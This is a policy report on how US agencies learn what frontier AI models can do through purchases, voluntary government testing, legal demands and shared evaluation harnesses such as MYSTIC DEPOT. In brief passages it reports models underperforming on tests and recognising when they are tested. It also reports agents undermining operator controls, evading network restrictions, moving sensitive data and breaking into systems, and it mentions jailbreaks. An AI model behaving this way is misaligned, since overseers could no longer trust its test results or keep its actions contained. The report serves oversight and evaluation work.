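# How governments learn what frontier AI can do through procurement and information-gathering powers

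## What do governments want to know about frontier AI, and by what routes can they find out?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities are at or near the highest yet reached. "General-purpose" means a single model can write software, answer questions in chemistry, summarise documents and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few private companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models. The American developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

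Governments buy frontier AI models, worry about what criminals and foreign states might do with them, and in some places regulate the companies that make them. They need evidence for all of this, but developers hold most of it, and governments find it hard to produce their own. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and expected the largest training runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs kept growing at their recent rate. Governments are also short of staff and hardware. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, an America First Policy Institute brief that argues for bigger budgets, reports that US Central Command acquired 28 Nvidia H100 AI chips for classified work in 2025, when commercial operators routinely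 built data centres with tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The brief also compares a federal pay ceiling of about $250,000 with median pay of more than $500,000 for software engineers in the AI industry.

### What developers know and governments do not

A developer knows what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues write that outsiders often cannot see this information. They add that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public, so an official who studies only released products sees an earlier stage of the technology.

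Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal systems are hard to observe because outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them. Once a product is released, users complain about it, researchers and competitors examine it, and journalists write about it. The internal version may also behave differently. Staff often work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and a company may let such a model read private code, launch training runs or direct other AI systems. Kwon and Casper contrast internal AI use with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies file trial protocols before testing begins.

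The missing details are often quite specific. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what outsiders would need to ask, including the share of a company's internal computing that goes to its internally deployed models, how long those models run without a person steering them, and the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. Outsiders can see companies' plans only in outline. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher by March of 2028", but a government planning for that date would want to know which training runs are part of that effort and how they are going. For incidents, ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten practices that US agencies recently issued for cases in which an AI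 agent, a model that acts on a computer by itself, undermines its operator's controls during training or testing. All ten are voluntary, including the recommendation to notify the government.

Companies have good reasons for keeping some information secret. Details of a training process are valuable to rivals, and Charnock and colleagues point out that details of a safety system can help an attacker evade it. They also worry that news of one company moving computing power towards internal research would push its competitors to do the same. They propose that companies publish summaries and give the sensitive material to regulators and trusted third parties through secure channels. On that view, commercial secrecy is a much weaker argument against telling a government in confidence than against telling the public everything.

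*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. This seems less likely than it once was for the large American developers that now submit some of their models for government testing. Officials could still be unaware of a dangerous model if its developer has no such arrangement, or if an established developer keeps the model in-house.

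Secrecy explains only part of what governments don't know. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which pre-release tests often fail to predict real-world behaviour. Some of what a government wants to know is therefore not recorded anywhere, and someone has to test or use the model to find out.

### What a government would do with the knowledge

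Governments need different information for different decisions. For all of them, it matters whether the information describes a model with or without its safeguards, because a model can be far more dangerous without them. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that keep a model's users from some of its capabilities.

| Kind of knowledge | A typical question | Decisions it serves |
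|---|---|---|
| Capability without safeguards | Can the model find and exploit unknown flaws in software? | Warning of threats; defence planning |
| Capability with safeguards | How much of that can an ordinary user get from the public version? | Regulation; advice to the developer before release |
| What is coming next | What is the company training now, and when will it be ready? | Defence planning; budgets; the timing of new rules |
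| Security | Could a foreign intelligence service steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model? | Counter-intelligence; security requirements |
| Failure in use | How often does the model make errors or exceed its instructions in an agency's own work? | Purchasing; limits on military use |

Advocates of opposite policies want much the same information. The America First Policy Institute wants a government office to watch trends in AI partly so that officials can remove regulations before they hold the industry back. Its main example is the present electricity shortage, which it argues a small team tracking the growth of computing power could have foreseen years earlier. *The Closing Window* recommends that governments track capabilities so that they know when to restrain development. But the institute proposes voluntary, confidential reports from companies, whereas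 *The Closing Window* proposes mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, with legal protection for employees who speak out.

### Why one model can produce many test scores

Capability elicitation is the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to try to bring out the most a model can do. It is easy to underestimate how much elicitation affects a test result.

Suppose an agency wants to know whether a model can find a particular software flaw, and the model succeeds on one attempt in ten. A tester who tries once will probably report that the model cannot do it. A tester who makes ten independent attempts has about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of seeing at least one success. If the tester also gives the model a tool for running code, and this raises the success rate to three in ten, that chance rises to about 97 per cent (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If the same tester uses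 the public version, whose safeguards block the request, all ten attempts fail.

All of these results are correct. A patient attacker resembles the tester with ten attempts and a tool, and the model's refusals will not stop an attacker who steals the model or finds a "jailbreak" (a prompt that gets round the safeguards). To get warning of threats, a government needs testers who try hard to draw out what the model can do with its safeguards off. To judge the product on sale, it needs to test the safeguards too. A statement that a model "passed" or "failed" is usable only if it also says how the model was tested.

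Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. Bengio and colleagues report that the results of red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, vary with the team's members, their instructions, the number of rounds and the tools the model has. Failing to find a danger is therefore weak evidence that there is none. In some experiments, models have also underperformed on tests, and they have become better at telling a test from real use.

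High scores can also mislead because the model may have seen the questions during training. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds such tests, made this point in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* when he argued that governments need their own tests. Scale has a commercial interest in saying so, but the problem is well known. Its new test, DualChem, has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, and Scale has kept the data out of circulation. The best of roughly 30 models answered about 67 per cent correctly. Models usually answered questions even when they recognised them as potentially dangerous.

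Even a sound score does not show how much danger a model poses. *The Closing Window* notes that work on threat models, step-by-step accounts of how somebody could use an AI system to cause harm, is still at an early stage, and without them officials have no agreed way to turn a score into a level of risk.

### How quickly the answers go out of date

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before, which is at least a threefold rise. If that growth is steady, a six-month-old result understates the length of task a current model can manage by a factor of about 1.7. Later models have already gone well past the half-hour figure.

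Capabilities also improve without new models. Developers now get much of their improvement from techniques they apply after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. An agency's test of a model in March may therefore be a poor guide to what the same model can do in September, if its users have since given it better tools and more computing time. Change is even more continuous inside companies because, as Kwon and Casper observe, an internal system has no release dates to separate one version from the next. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report test scores for internal models at every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner, whereas major legislation typically takes years.

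A government that wants to stay informed thus needs a way of asking again and again.

### Buying, voluntary submission and legal demand

An agency that buys a model can see how it performs on the agency's own data and tasks, but learns little about what the company is building beyond the version it sells. The main buyer discussed here is the Department of Defense, which the US government has also called the Department of War since September 2025. Buying is the best route for learning how a model fails in practice, but it is also the route least likely to spread that knowledge. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) points out that states hesitate to reveal where they use AI in diplomacy and security, while commercial and contractual pressures discourage developers from disclosing failures in classified settings. As a result, one agency may learn a lot that regulators, and perhaps other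 agencies, never find out.

Voluntary submission can show a government a model that no customer has yet seen, but the company decides which model to hand over, when, and on what terms. Three bodies matter most here:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models by agreement with developers. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department.
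- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government body that does the same.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US agency for signals intelligence and cybersecurity. Its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" because of their cyber capabilities, under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026.

CAISI, still better known by that name, was recently renamed, as NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows. The new name is consistent with an order of 29 September 2026 that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that by May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of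 them on unreleased advanced models, and that developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Ordinary purchasers do not get such access. CAISI is small, however. The America First Policy Institute counted 20 to 30 full-time staff and $30 million in total funding since 2024, compared with more than $330 million for the British institute.

The NSA wants the voluntary route to cover all AI models, but it cannot compel developers to give it access. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reports that the agency has a key role in the new testing programme, though its deputy director did not say which companies take part. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), officials acting under the executive order ask participating developers for up to 30 days of access before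 a covered model goes to its first outside partners.

A legal demand can force a company to hand over records it would rather keep private, such as training plans and internal test results, but these give the government the company's account of a model rather than a chance to examine it directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in the Commerce Department, has more experience of such demands than any other US body. It runs mandatory surveys of industries that matter to national defence under section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" (quoted in Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*).

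Powers to compel information are also limited, because officials must know whom to ask and what to ask for. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which overseeing internal models requires information that only oversight could compel. A purchase or voluntary test can help break this circle. An agency that sees an unexpected jump in one model's cyber skills has a reason to ask what the developer is training next, and knows roughly which records would contain the answer.

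## What does a defence or intelligence agency learn by buying a frontier model?

An agency that buys a frontier model learns something about it at every step, from writing down what it needs to watching staff use the model on real work. How much it learns depends heavily on the contract, because after the sale a vendor has little reason to provide test access, warnings of changes or records of failures unless it is required to.

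### Stating the need

An agency has to describe the job it wants done and decide how it will judge the result. Maven, a Department of Defense programme, uses AI to find potential targets in imagery for people to assess. The department at first funded it without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities quickly. Officials later found that they could not hold vendors to the weekly deliveries the work depended on. They are now adding performance measures before they award follow-on contracts, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

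Agencies also need people who understand the technology. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that they struggled to write criteria for choosing between bids because they had too little technical expertise. Agencies also sometimes receive AI they didn't ask for. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, acquired software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot that GSA hadn't requested. Agencies get new capabilities sooner this way, but GAO warns that without contract terms on AI they run a higher risk of unexpected costs and of "model drift", a decline in reliability over time.

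### Choosing the contract form

US agencies usually buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's standard purchasing rules. These include rules for deciding who may use which data, and a mistake in applying them can stop an agency from sharing what it learns. The Federal Emergency Management Agency bought a model that assessed disaster damage from aerial images but did not obtain certain data rights when it awarded the contract, so it could not share the model's outputs with other federal bodies or the states.

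Ordinary contracts are also slow. Senior officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that an award can take two years, by which time the available models will have changed. An agency can save time by placing an order under an existing contract, but it then has less control over the terms. FEMA bought generative AI for hazard planning this way and found that it could not require the vendor to test the system after the award.

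An agency that does not yet know what to ask for can use a commercial solutions opening. It publishes a problem instead of a detailed specification, and companies propose products that they already sell or are developing. From the proposals, the agency learns what the market offers, as the companies describe it, and at what prices. Proposals made outside this process can also reveal prices. The Army rejected one for targeting software that would have cost around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in licence fees alone.

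Other transactions are US agreements that fall outside most ordinary procurement rules and are used for prototypes and fast purchases of technology. The Defense Intelligence Agency's chief AI officer said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Agencies Accelerate AI Acquisition as Frontier Models Evolve* that the agency uses them to acquire capabilities "in a matter of weeks, sometimes days". The agency and the vendor negotiate most of the terms, so the agency can ask for more information than a standard contract would provide, but it can also end up with less. GAO has found that other transactions carry a risk of reduced accountability and transparency.

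An agency has to decide whether to buy a model as a product or a service. Most of the agreements GAO studied in depth were for services. A vendor that runs the model can update it at any time, so what the agency learned earlier may no longer apply. Open models give the buyer more control because users can inspect and modify them, as TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* explains. An agency can also keep its own copy of an open model and go back to it later.

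### Accreditation, deployment and use

Before staff can use a system, an official has to grant it an authorisation to operate. Security reviewers want to know where the model runs, who can reach it and where the agency's data goes. They learn a lot about the computers and networks around the model, but may learn little about what the model can do.

An agency that uses a model can learn that it creates security risks by combining information, which a review of each source document would not show. Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom gives a hypothetical example in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. A military organisation lets a model read its maintenance schedules, supply records, equipment data and deployment plans, each properly protected. Somebody asks which units will probably have readiness problems in the next 60 days, and the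 model produces an assessment of the force's weak points that no single document contained.

Once staff use a model on their own material, they find faults that a general test would probably not reveal. FEMA's staff noticed that their damage-assessment model had trouble telling types of dwelling apart, and they expected more errors in regions that looked unlike those in its training images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency wants to monitor its AI agents continuously so that it can withdraw and rework any that behave oddly.

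An agency can negotiate for several kinds of information beyond what its staff happen to notice. The wording of each term matters as much as whether the contract includes it.

| Term | What the agency gains | What the wording has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Test access | Results on the agency's own tasks, before and after the award | Whether testers get a version with fewer safeguards, and whether they may repeat tests after an update |
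| Notice of model changes | Warning that old results may no longer hold | How many days' notice the vendor gives, and whether new filters, instructions or tools count as a change |
| Usage logs | A record of requests, answers, refusals and actions | Who keeps the logs, for how long, and which other agencies may read them |
| Incident reports | News of failures that the agency's own staff did not see | What counts as an incident, and whether the duty extends to other customers and the company's internal tests |
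| Documentation | The developer's account of the model's training, limits and test results | How the agency can check the account, and who answers if the seller is a reseller |

The Department of Defense already has standard wording for requiring AI vendors to disclose information. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October 2026 that gives contracting staff templates for choosing transparency requirements, telling vendors which documents to submit and writing these duties into the contract. Staff must obtain enough information to judge whether a language model meets President Trump's rules on truthfulness and political neutrality, but they could use the same templates to ask about dangerous capabilities. An attachment to the memo cautions that sources closer to the original developer generally have more information to give, so an agency that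 buys through a reseller may learn less about the same model.

### The July 2025 awards

On 14 July 2025 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million, the most the government can spend under the agreement. Together the four awards could cost up to $800 million, but they may have cost much less. CDAO called the awards contracts in its announcement, but GAO identifies them more precisely as other transactions.

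Learning was one of the stated aims of the awards, which CDAO (2025) said would broaden the department's use and experience of frontier AI and help the companies understand national security needs. The main work was to develop "agentic" workflows for a variety of missions, in which a model carries out a multi-step task. The companies offered more than their public products. According to TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’*, OpenAI's offer included custom models for national security, and Anthropic proposed to build prototypes with attention to reliability and hostile attacks.

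The contracts also required all four companies to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", according to The Intercept (2026), which obtained the documents through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The department wanted to understand the risks of upcoming models and features so that it could avoid "strategic surprise". Customers do not usually buy such forecasts, which partly fill the biggest gap in what a purchase normally reveals, namely information about forthcoming models. The contract language does not specify how detailed the forecasts had to be or show whether they were accurate.

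### GenAI.mil and the classified networks

The most visible successor to the awards is GenAI.mil, a portal through which the department's staff use commercial models. It opened in December 2025 with only a military version of Google's Gemini (Fortune, 2026). *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on 31 August 2026. Yet in February, Breaking Defense (2026) had already described Anthropic's Claude as the only one of the four companies' models still missing from the portal. Evidently, a model can take half a year to become available after it is announced. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy requires vendors to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, according to the website Konrad Defense.

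Take-up was fast once the portal opened, although early reactions were mixed (DefenseScoop, 2026). Before the portal, "maybe 80,000" people in the whole department used AI, according to its chief digital officer, Cameron Stanley, in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. In February, a defence official told DefenseScoop that the portal had had 1.1 million unique users. The department counted 1.7 million by the end of August, and *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a further jump in September.

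Usage figures for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, are weak evidence of what its models can do. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users by May, or about 44 each over roughly five months. Most of the tasks were administrative, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. A million people drafting routine documents will find many small errors, and the department can learn a lot from them if it keeps and studies the logs. But routine paperwork rarely tests the limits of a frontier model, and it won't show whether the model can plan a cyberattack.

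GenAI.mil handles unclassified work, some of it sensitive. For classified networks, the department signed agreements in May 2026 with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. Anthropic was not among them because of a dispute over permitted uses, and by September the department was preparing to move its remaining classified work off Claude. The department could learn much more from some of the eight agreements than from others. Nvidia's covers open models whose inner workings staff can examine. Reflection AI had not yet released a model when it signed, so the department had nothing from the company to examine at that point.

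On classified networks, officials can watch a model work with secret material, which outside researchers cannot do. The developer may not have access to records of this work either, in which case it can't diagnose a failure unless the department describes it. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use. The more a military version differs from the public one, the less the department's experience with it applies to the public one.

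### What Memorandum 11 asks of buyers

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. It directs defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced frontier models, from a range of suppliers, available to their staff "without delay". Section 4(a) requires the agencies to update their purchasing so that they can adopt these models quickly. The aim is to close the gap between what national security staff and the public can use.

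Having current models from several vendors would improve what agencies learn as well as what they can do. Officials with an 18-month-old model know about the frontier as it was 18 months ago. With current models from three vendors, they can also give all three the same task. If all three fail, the task is probably beyond today's technology, but if only one fails, the problem is more likely to be that model or how staff are using it.

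The memorandum also covers changes to a model already in service. Under section 2(c), agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that their missions depend on, or "materially modify" it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". This is stronger than a right to notice because the government can refuse the change. But the memorandum does not define a material modification. A new model would surely count, but an adjustment to a safety filter, or to the hidden instructions that shape a model's answers, might not.

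The demand to approve each update also conflicts with the demand to adopt updates quickly. With three vendors that each update their model every month, an agency would face 36 decisions a year. Its staff will often work with an older version than the public has if it studies each update carefully, but if it approves updates within days, it will often know little about what has changed. An agency could ease the problem by running the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks, provided the contract obliges the vendor to keep the old one available.

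For now, the national security memorandum's policies are instructions to agencies, and a vendor must notify the government only if its contract requires it. In its advice to contractors, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring says it expects the policies to become contract requirements.

Agencies had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to complete the purchasing review. Section 4(a) does not require them to publish the result or report it to the White House, and it is not publicly clear whether they finished on time. Some events over the summer fit the memorandum's aims, most notably the arrival of ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil, but that plan predated the memorandum by months, as did the first moves to bring more vendors onto classified networks. The procurement templates issued on 20 October, 17 days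 after the deadline, implement a different order, from July 2025, on bias in AI. The memorandum also gave agencies until 3 October to begin exchanging data and models that several of them need, and to submit standard testing methods for review. The model exchanges could matter a great deal here because they would let one agency examine what another has bought.

### Does being a customer build understanding?

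From October 2024 to April 2026, GAO's auditors examined 13 AI acquisitions in depth: four at the Department of Defense, four at the Department of Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs and two at GSA. They analysed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025, read the agencies' policies and interviewed the officials involved. They also interviewed Commerce Department staff about the department's government-wide work. GAO picked the cases for variety, so they are not representative of federal AI purchases in general. Only four of the 13 involved generative AI, and the auditors looked at the July 2025 awards less closely.

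None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases. Officials said this was because their policies did not require it, and GAO confirmed that the policies did not. The White House budget office had told agencies to share what they learned about buying AI through an online repository that GSA would build, but the four had no process for gathering lessons to share. Officials at all four agencies said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own.

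The harm from not recording these lessons is clearest at Veterans Affairs, which tested a system that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts. Officials dropped it in January 2023 because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the price. They did not record their reasons, although the department had several other AI purchases under way for suicide prevention. FEMA's staff likewise kept no record of what they had told their vendor about the confusion between types of dwelling. The agency then extended its use of that vendor for another 12 months, and has since retired the system.

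GAO recommended that the four agencies each require their officials to collect lessons, including useful contract clauses, and submit them to the shared repository. All of them agreed, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026.

The study partly supports the claim that customers learn. Maven's staff wrote better contracts after their early ones failed, and began awarding small contracts to several vendors to try each system before committing to a larger one. GSA repeats the same tests on leading models over time to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. In these cases, however, the people who learned were mostly those who ran the programme. When they move to other jobs, an agency with no written record loses much of what they learned.

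Claims of success need similar care. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the department's GenAI Task Force, says that his team built an AI agent alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division and cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. He says a second agent cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. If these figures are right, the department has learned something valuable about where the technology is useful, but it did so by sending technical staff to work with the units, not just by buying a model. The figures also come from the team that built the tools, and they measure time saved. An 85 per cent saving is worth much less if somebody later has to find and correct the agent's mistakes.

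### What the seller still controls

Unless the contract provides otherwise, a buyer does not see the developer's unreleased models or the details of how the purchased model was trained. Without those details, an agency cannot tell whether a model did well in a trial because it was trained on similar tasks. Even an agency with a full copy of an open model's weights cannot determine from them how the model was trained.

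It is less clear whether an agency learns how a model behaves without safeguards. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the department asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Staff using such a model would see more of its underlying capability than the public does. But a model that seldom refuses may still have other safeguards, such as filters and monitoring, and a request in a contract document does not show what OpenAI delivered. Finding out what a model can do also takes deliberate effort, and most GenAI.mil users have other work to do.

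The agency depends on the seller to tell it about anything it cannot see for itself. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the July 2025 contracts on these grounds. She called it dubious to claim that the labs can help the department foresee the risks of their own models, and said the claim had dangerous implications. Her objection has some force, because a company that hopes for a follow-on award gains by playing up what its next model will do and playing down any danger that might delay the sale.

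The companies know more about their coming models than anyone else, so their forecasts are still worth having, but the value of those forecasts depends on whether the department can catch a bad one. It could ask each company for dated, testable predictions, such as whether the next model will find a certain class of software flaw without human help, and check them when the model arrives. After two or three releases, it would know whose forecasts to trust. A vague warning about "emerging cyber risks" would be useless for this, because almost any result would seem to confirm it.

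Congress may find it harder to learn what companies have told the agencies. According to Crowell & Moring, an order of 20 November 2026 requires federal contractors to notify the White House and the contracting agency immediately when Congress asks about their work or communications with the executive branch. The order also requires contractors to follow instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers privileged. A committee could still ask for a company's risk forecasts, but the government that bought them would learn of the request at once and might tell the company not to answer.

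## How do defence and intelligence agencies test the models they buy?

To avoid relying on a vendor's claims, an agency has to test the model on work like its own. US officials call this process TEVV, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its design requirements, and validation checks whether it is good enough for its intended use. For example, a model may meet a requirement to answer within five seconds but fail validation because analysts cannot trust its summaries.

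The Department of Defense has long tested equipment, but frontier models are unusually hard to test because they keep changing. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, a War on the Rocks commentary on the department's rapid adoption of AI, contrasts them with the narrow AI systems the department has used for years, which do one task and stay fixed. One thorough test before deployment suited those systems, but it is a poor guide to a model that does many tasks and gets monthly updates from its vendor.

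### Turning a mission into tasks

Suppose an intelligence agency wants a model to help analysts summarise overnight reports about shipping at a foreign port. "Good at summarising" is too vague to measure, so testers divide the work into smaller jobs: finding the relevant reports, extracting ships' names and dates, noticing contradictions, and writing a summary that doesn't overstate the evidence. They then write tasks for each job. One task might contain 20 reports, two of which give different departure dates for the same ship, and the model passes only if it points out the conflict.

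Some test questions should have no answer, such as one about a ship that appears in none of the reports. War on the Rocks cites results from HalluLens, a test of how often models make things up, in which frontier models invented answers about non-existent things up to 94 per cent of the time. Newer models may do better, but an agency that asked only answerable questions would not detect the problem.

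Testers also need a baseline to compare the scores with, and the most useful one is probably the performance of analysts working without AI. *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the department also wants baselines from open models. If an unchanged copy of an open model scores lower than before, something has probably gone wrong with the test.

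Military users need measurements that commercial tests often leave out. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* suggests measuring how quickly a model responds when a decision is urgent, how much its performance drops under stress and how easily an enemy can manipulate it. It also recommends separate tests for regional commands, since a model that does well on European data may do badly in the Pacific.

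### Keeping the questions out of training data

A benchmark is a set of tasks with rules for scoring them. The US Department of Defense has relied partly on companies to develop its benchmarks, including in a pilot with Scale AI that began in February 2024. The Federation of American Scientists wants the department to lead this work, because the department's staff know about classified threats and unusual cases that outside firms are unlikely to reproduce. If the government owns the benchmark, it can also control who sees the questions.

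Agencies can make test questions less likely to leak by writing new ones instead of adapting published ones, storing them offline and holding some back for later tests. They can also forbid the vendor to keep the questions or train on them. But if the model runs on the vendor's servers, the agency has to send the questions there and trust the vendor to comply. It can avoid this by running the model on its own isolated computers, if the vendor supplies a copy.

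Secrecy also makes a benchmark harder to improve. Outside researchers cannot point out bad questions, and developers don't see the failures they would need to fix. The NSA's classified cyber benchmark has the same drawback. An agency could let outsiders criticise the method by publishing a few sample tasks and keeping the rest secret.

### MYSTIC DEPOT

An evaluation harness is software that runs the same set of tests on different models and records the results. If every office writes its own, differences in scores may come from the software instead of the models.

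In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose a common evaluation harness, under the name MYSTIC DEPOT. The DIU buys commercial technology for the Department of Defense, and the Office coordinates the US intelligence agencies. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing*, they intended to use the harness across multiple programmes. They also wanted methods for writing benchmarks for unclassified, secret and top secret work.

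The harness they described has five main parts:

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Model interface | Connects different vendors' models to the same tests |
| Execution engine | Gives the model its tasks, files and tools, and runs each test |
| Measurement and scoring | Applies the scoring rules to the model's answers and actions |
| Output and reporting | Presents the results to the people who have to make a decision |
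| Continuous monitoring | Takes in new models automatically and evaluates them |

The test harness has to work on unclassified networks, in classified clouds and on air-gapped computers, which have no connection to outside networks. It also has to simulate operational stress and failing communications, because a model hosted in a distant data centre may score well when tested in an office but be useless to a unit that has lost its connection.

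DIU also asked for automated red-teaming, in which software sends a model known attack prompts and records its responses. The purpose, according to *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026), is to find out whether an enemy could hijack or confuse the military's own models. The harness must also let testers audit AI agents safely, since an agent can cause harm during the test itself. NSA (2026) guidance on such incidents describes agents that get round network restrictions, move sensitive data or exploit flaws to break into other systems. A harness for classified work might put an agent close to secret files, so testers need to isolate the agent and be able to stop it quickly.

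The US Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) said the test harness must give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors". Identical conditions don't guarantee this, because developers train their models to use tools in particular ways, and a good model can score poorly if the harness presents tools in an unfamiliar format. DIU could let each vendor adapt how the harness connects to its model, while holding all vendors to the same limits on time, tools and computing power.

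The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) is buying the harness through a commercial solutions opening. Under DIU's general procedure, companies send a short written brief, and the most promising go on to a pitch and then a full proposal. DIU uses this procedure to award other transaction agreements for prototypes, so even a successful bidder would probably begin with a trial version.

Companies had until 24 March 2026 to respond, and DIU does not appear to have announced an award since. In January, the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEVV) Capability Request for Information* (2026) had asked industry for ideas about how to test AI. The agencies were thus still looking for ways to test models after GenAI.mil had gained more than a million users.

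### Scoring, and how many tasks are enough

A computer can score a task that has an exact answer, such as a ship's departure date. Summaries and plans usually need an expert with a written scoring guide. Two experts should score some of the same answers independently. If they often disagree, the guide is too vague. Another AI model can score answers much faster, but testers first need to check its scores against the experts'.

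Even with perfect scoring, a small test can mislead a buyer. Suppose model A solves 34 of 50 mission tasks (68 per cent) and model B solves 29 (58 per cent). The 50 tasks are only a sample of the work analysts might give the models, so both percentages are uncertain. The Wilson method, a standard way of calculating this uncertainty, gives overlapping 95 per cent intervals of about 54–79 per cent for A and 44–71 per cent for B.

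These intervals overlap a great deal, but overlap alone does not settle the matter. The better check is an interval for the difference between the two scores. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates and n is the number of tasks per model, an approximate 95 per cent interval is:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Here model A leads model B by 10 percentage points, plus or minus 19. The data are consistent with anything from a 9-point lead for B to a 29-point lead for A, so the test doesn't establish which model is better.

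The agency can work out beforehand how many tasks it needs. Suppose the true success rates really are 68 and 58 per cent, and the agency wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap. Statisticians call this 80 per cent "power". The number of tasks per model is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent when the models are equally good, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent. The result is 7.84 × (0.2176 + 0.2436) ÷ 0.01, or about 360 tasks per model. With only 50 tasks per model, the agency would detect this gap about 18 per cent of the time. Detecting a 5-point gap would take about four times as many tasks as a 10-point gap, or more than 1,400 per model.

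The formula treats the two sets of results as independent. An agency that gives both models the same tasks often needs fewer, because it can compare the models task by task. If A alone solves 15 per cent of the tasks, B alone solves 5 per cent, and both succeed or both fail on the rest, about 150 tasks are enough.

The tasks must be independent of one another. Twenty questions about one set of reports provide much less evidence than 20 separate tasks, since a model that misreads the reports will probably get many of the questions wrong. Running one task 20 times shows how consistent the model is but doesn't cover any more of the mission.

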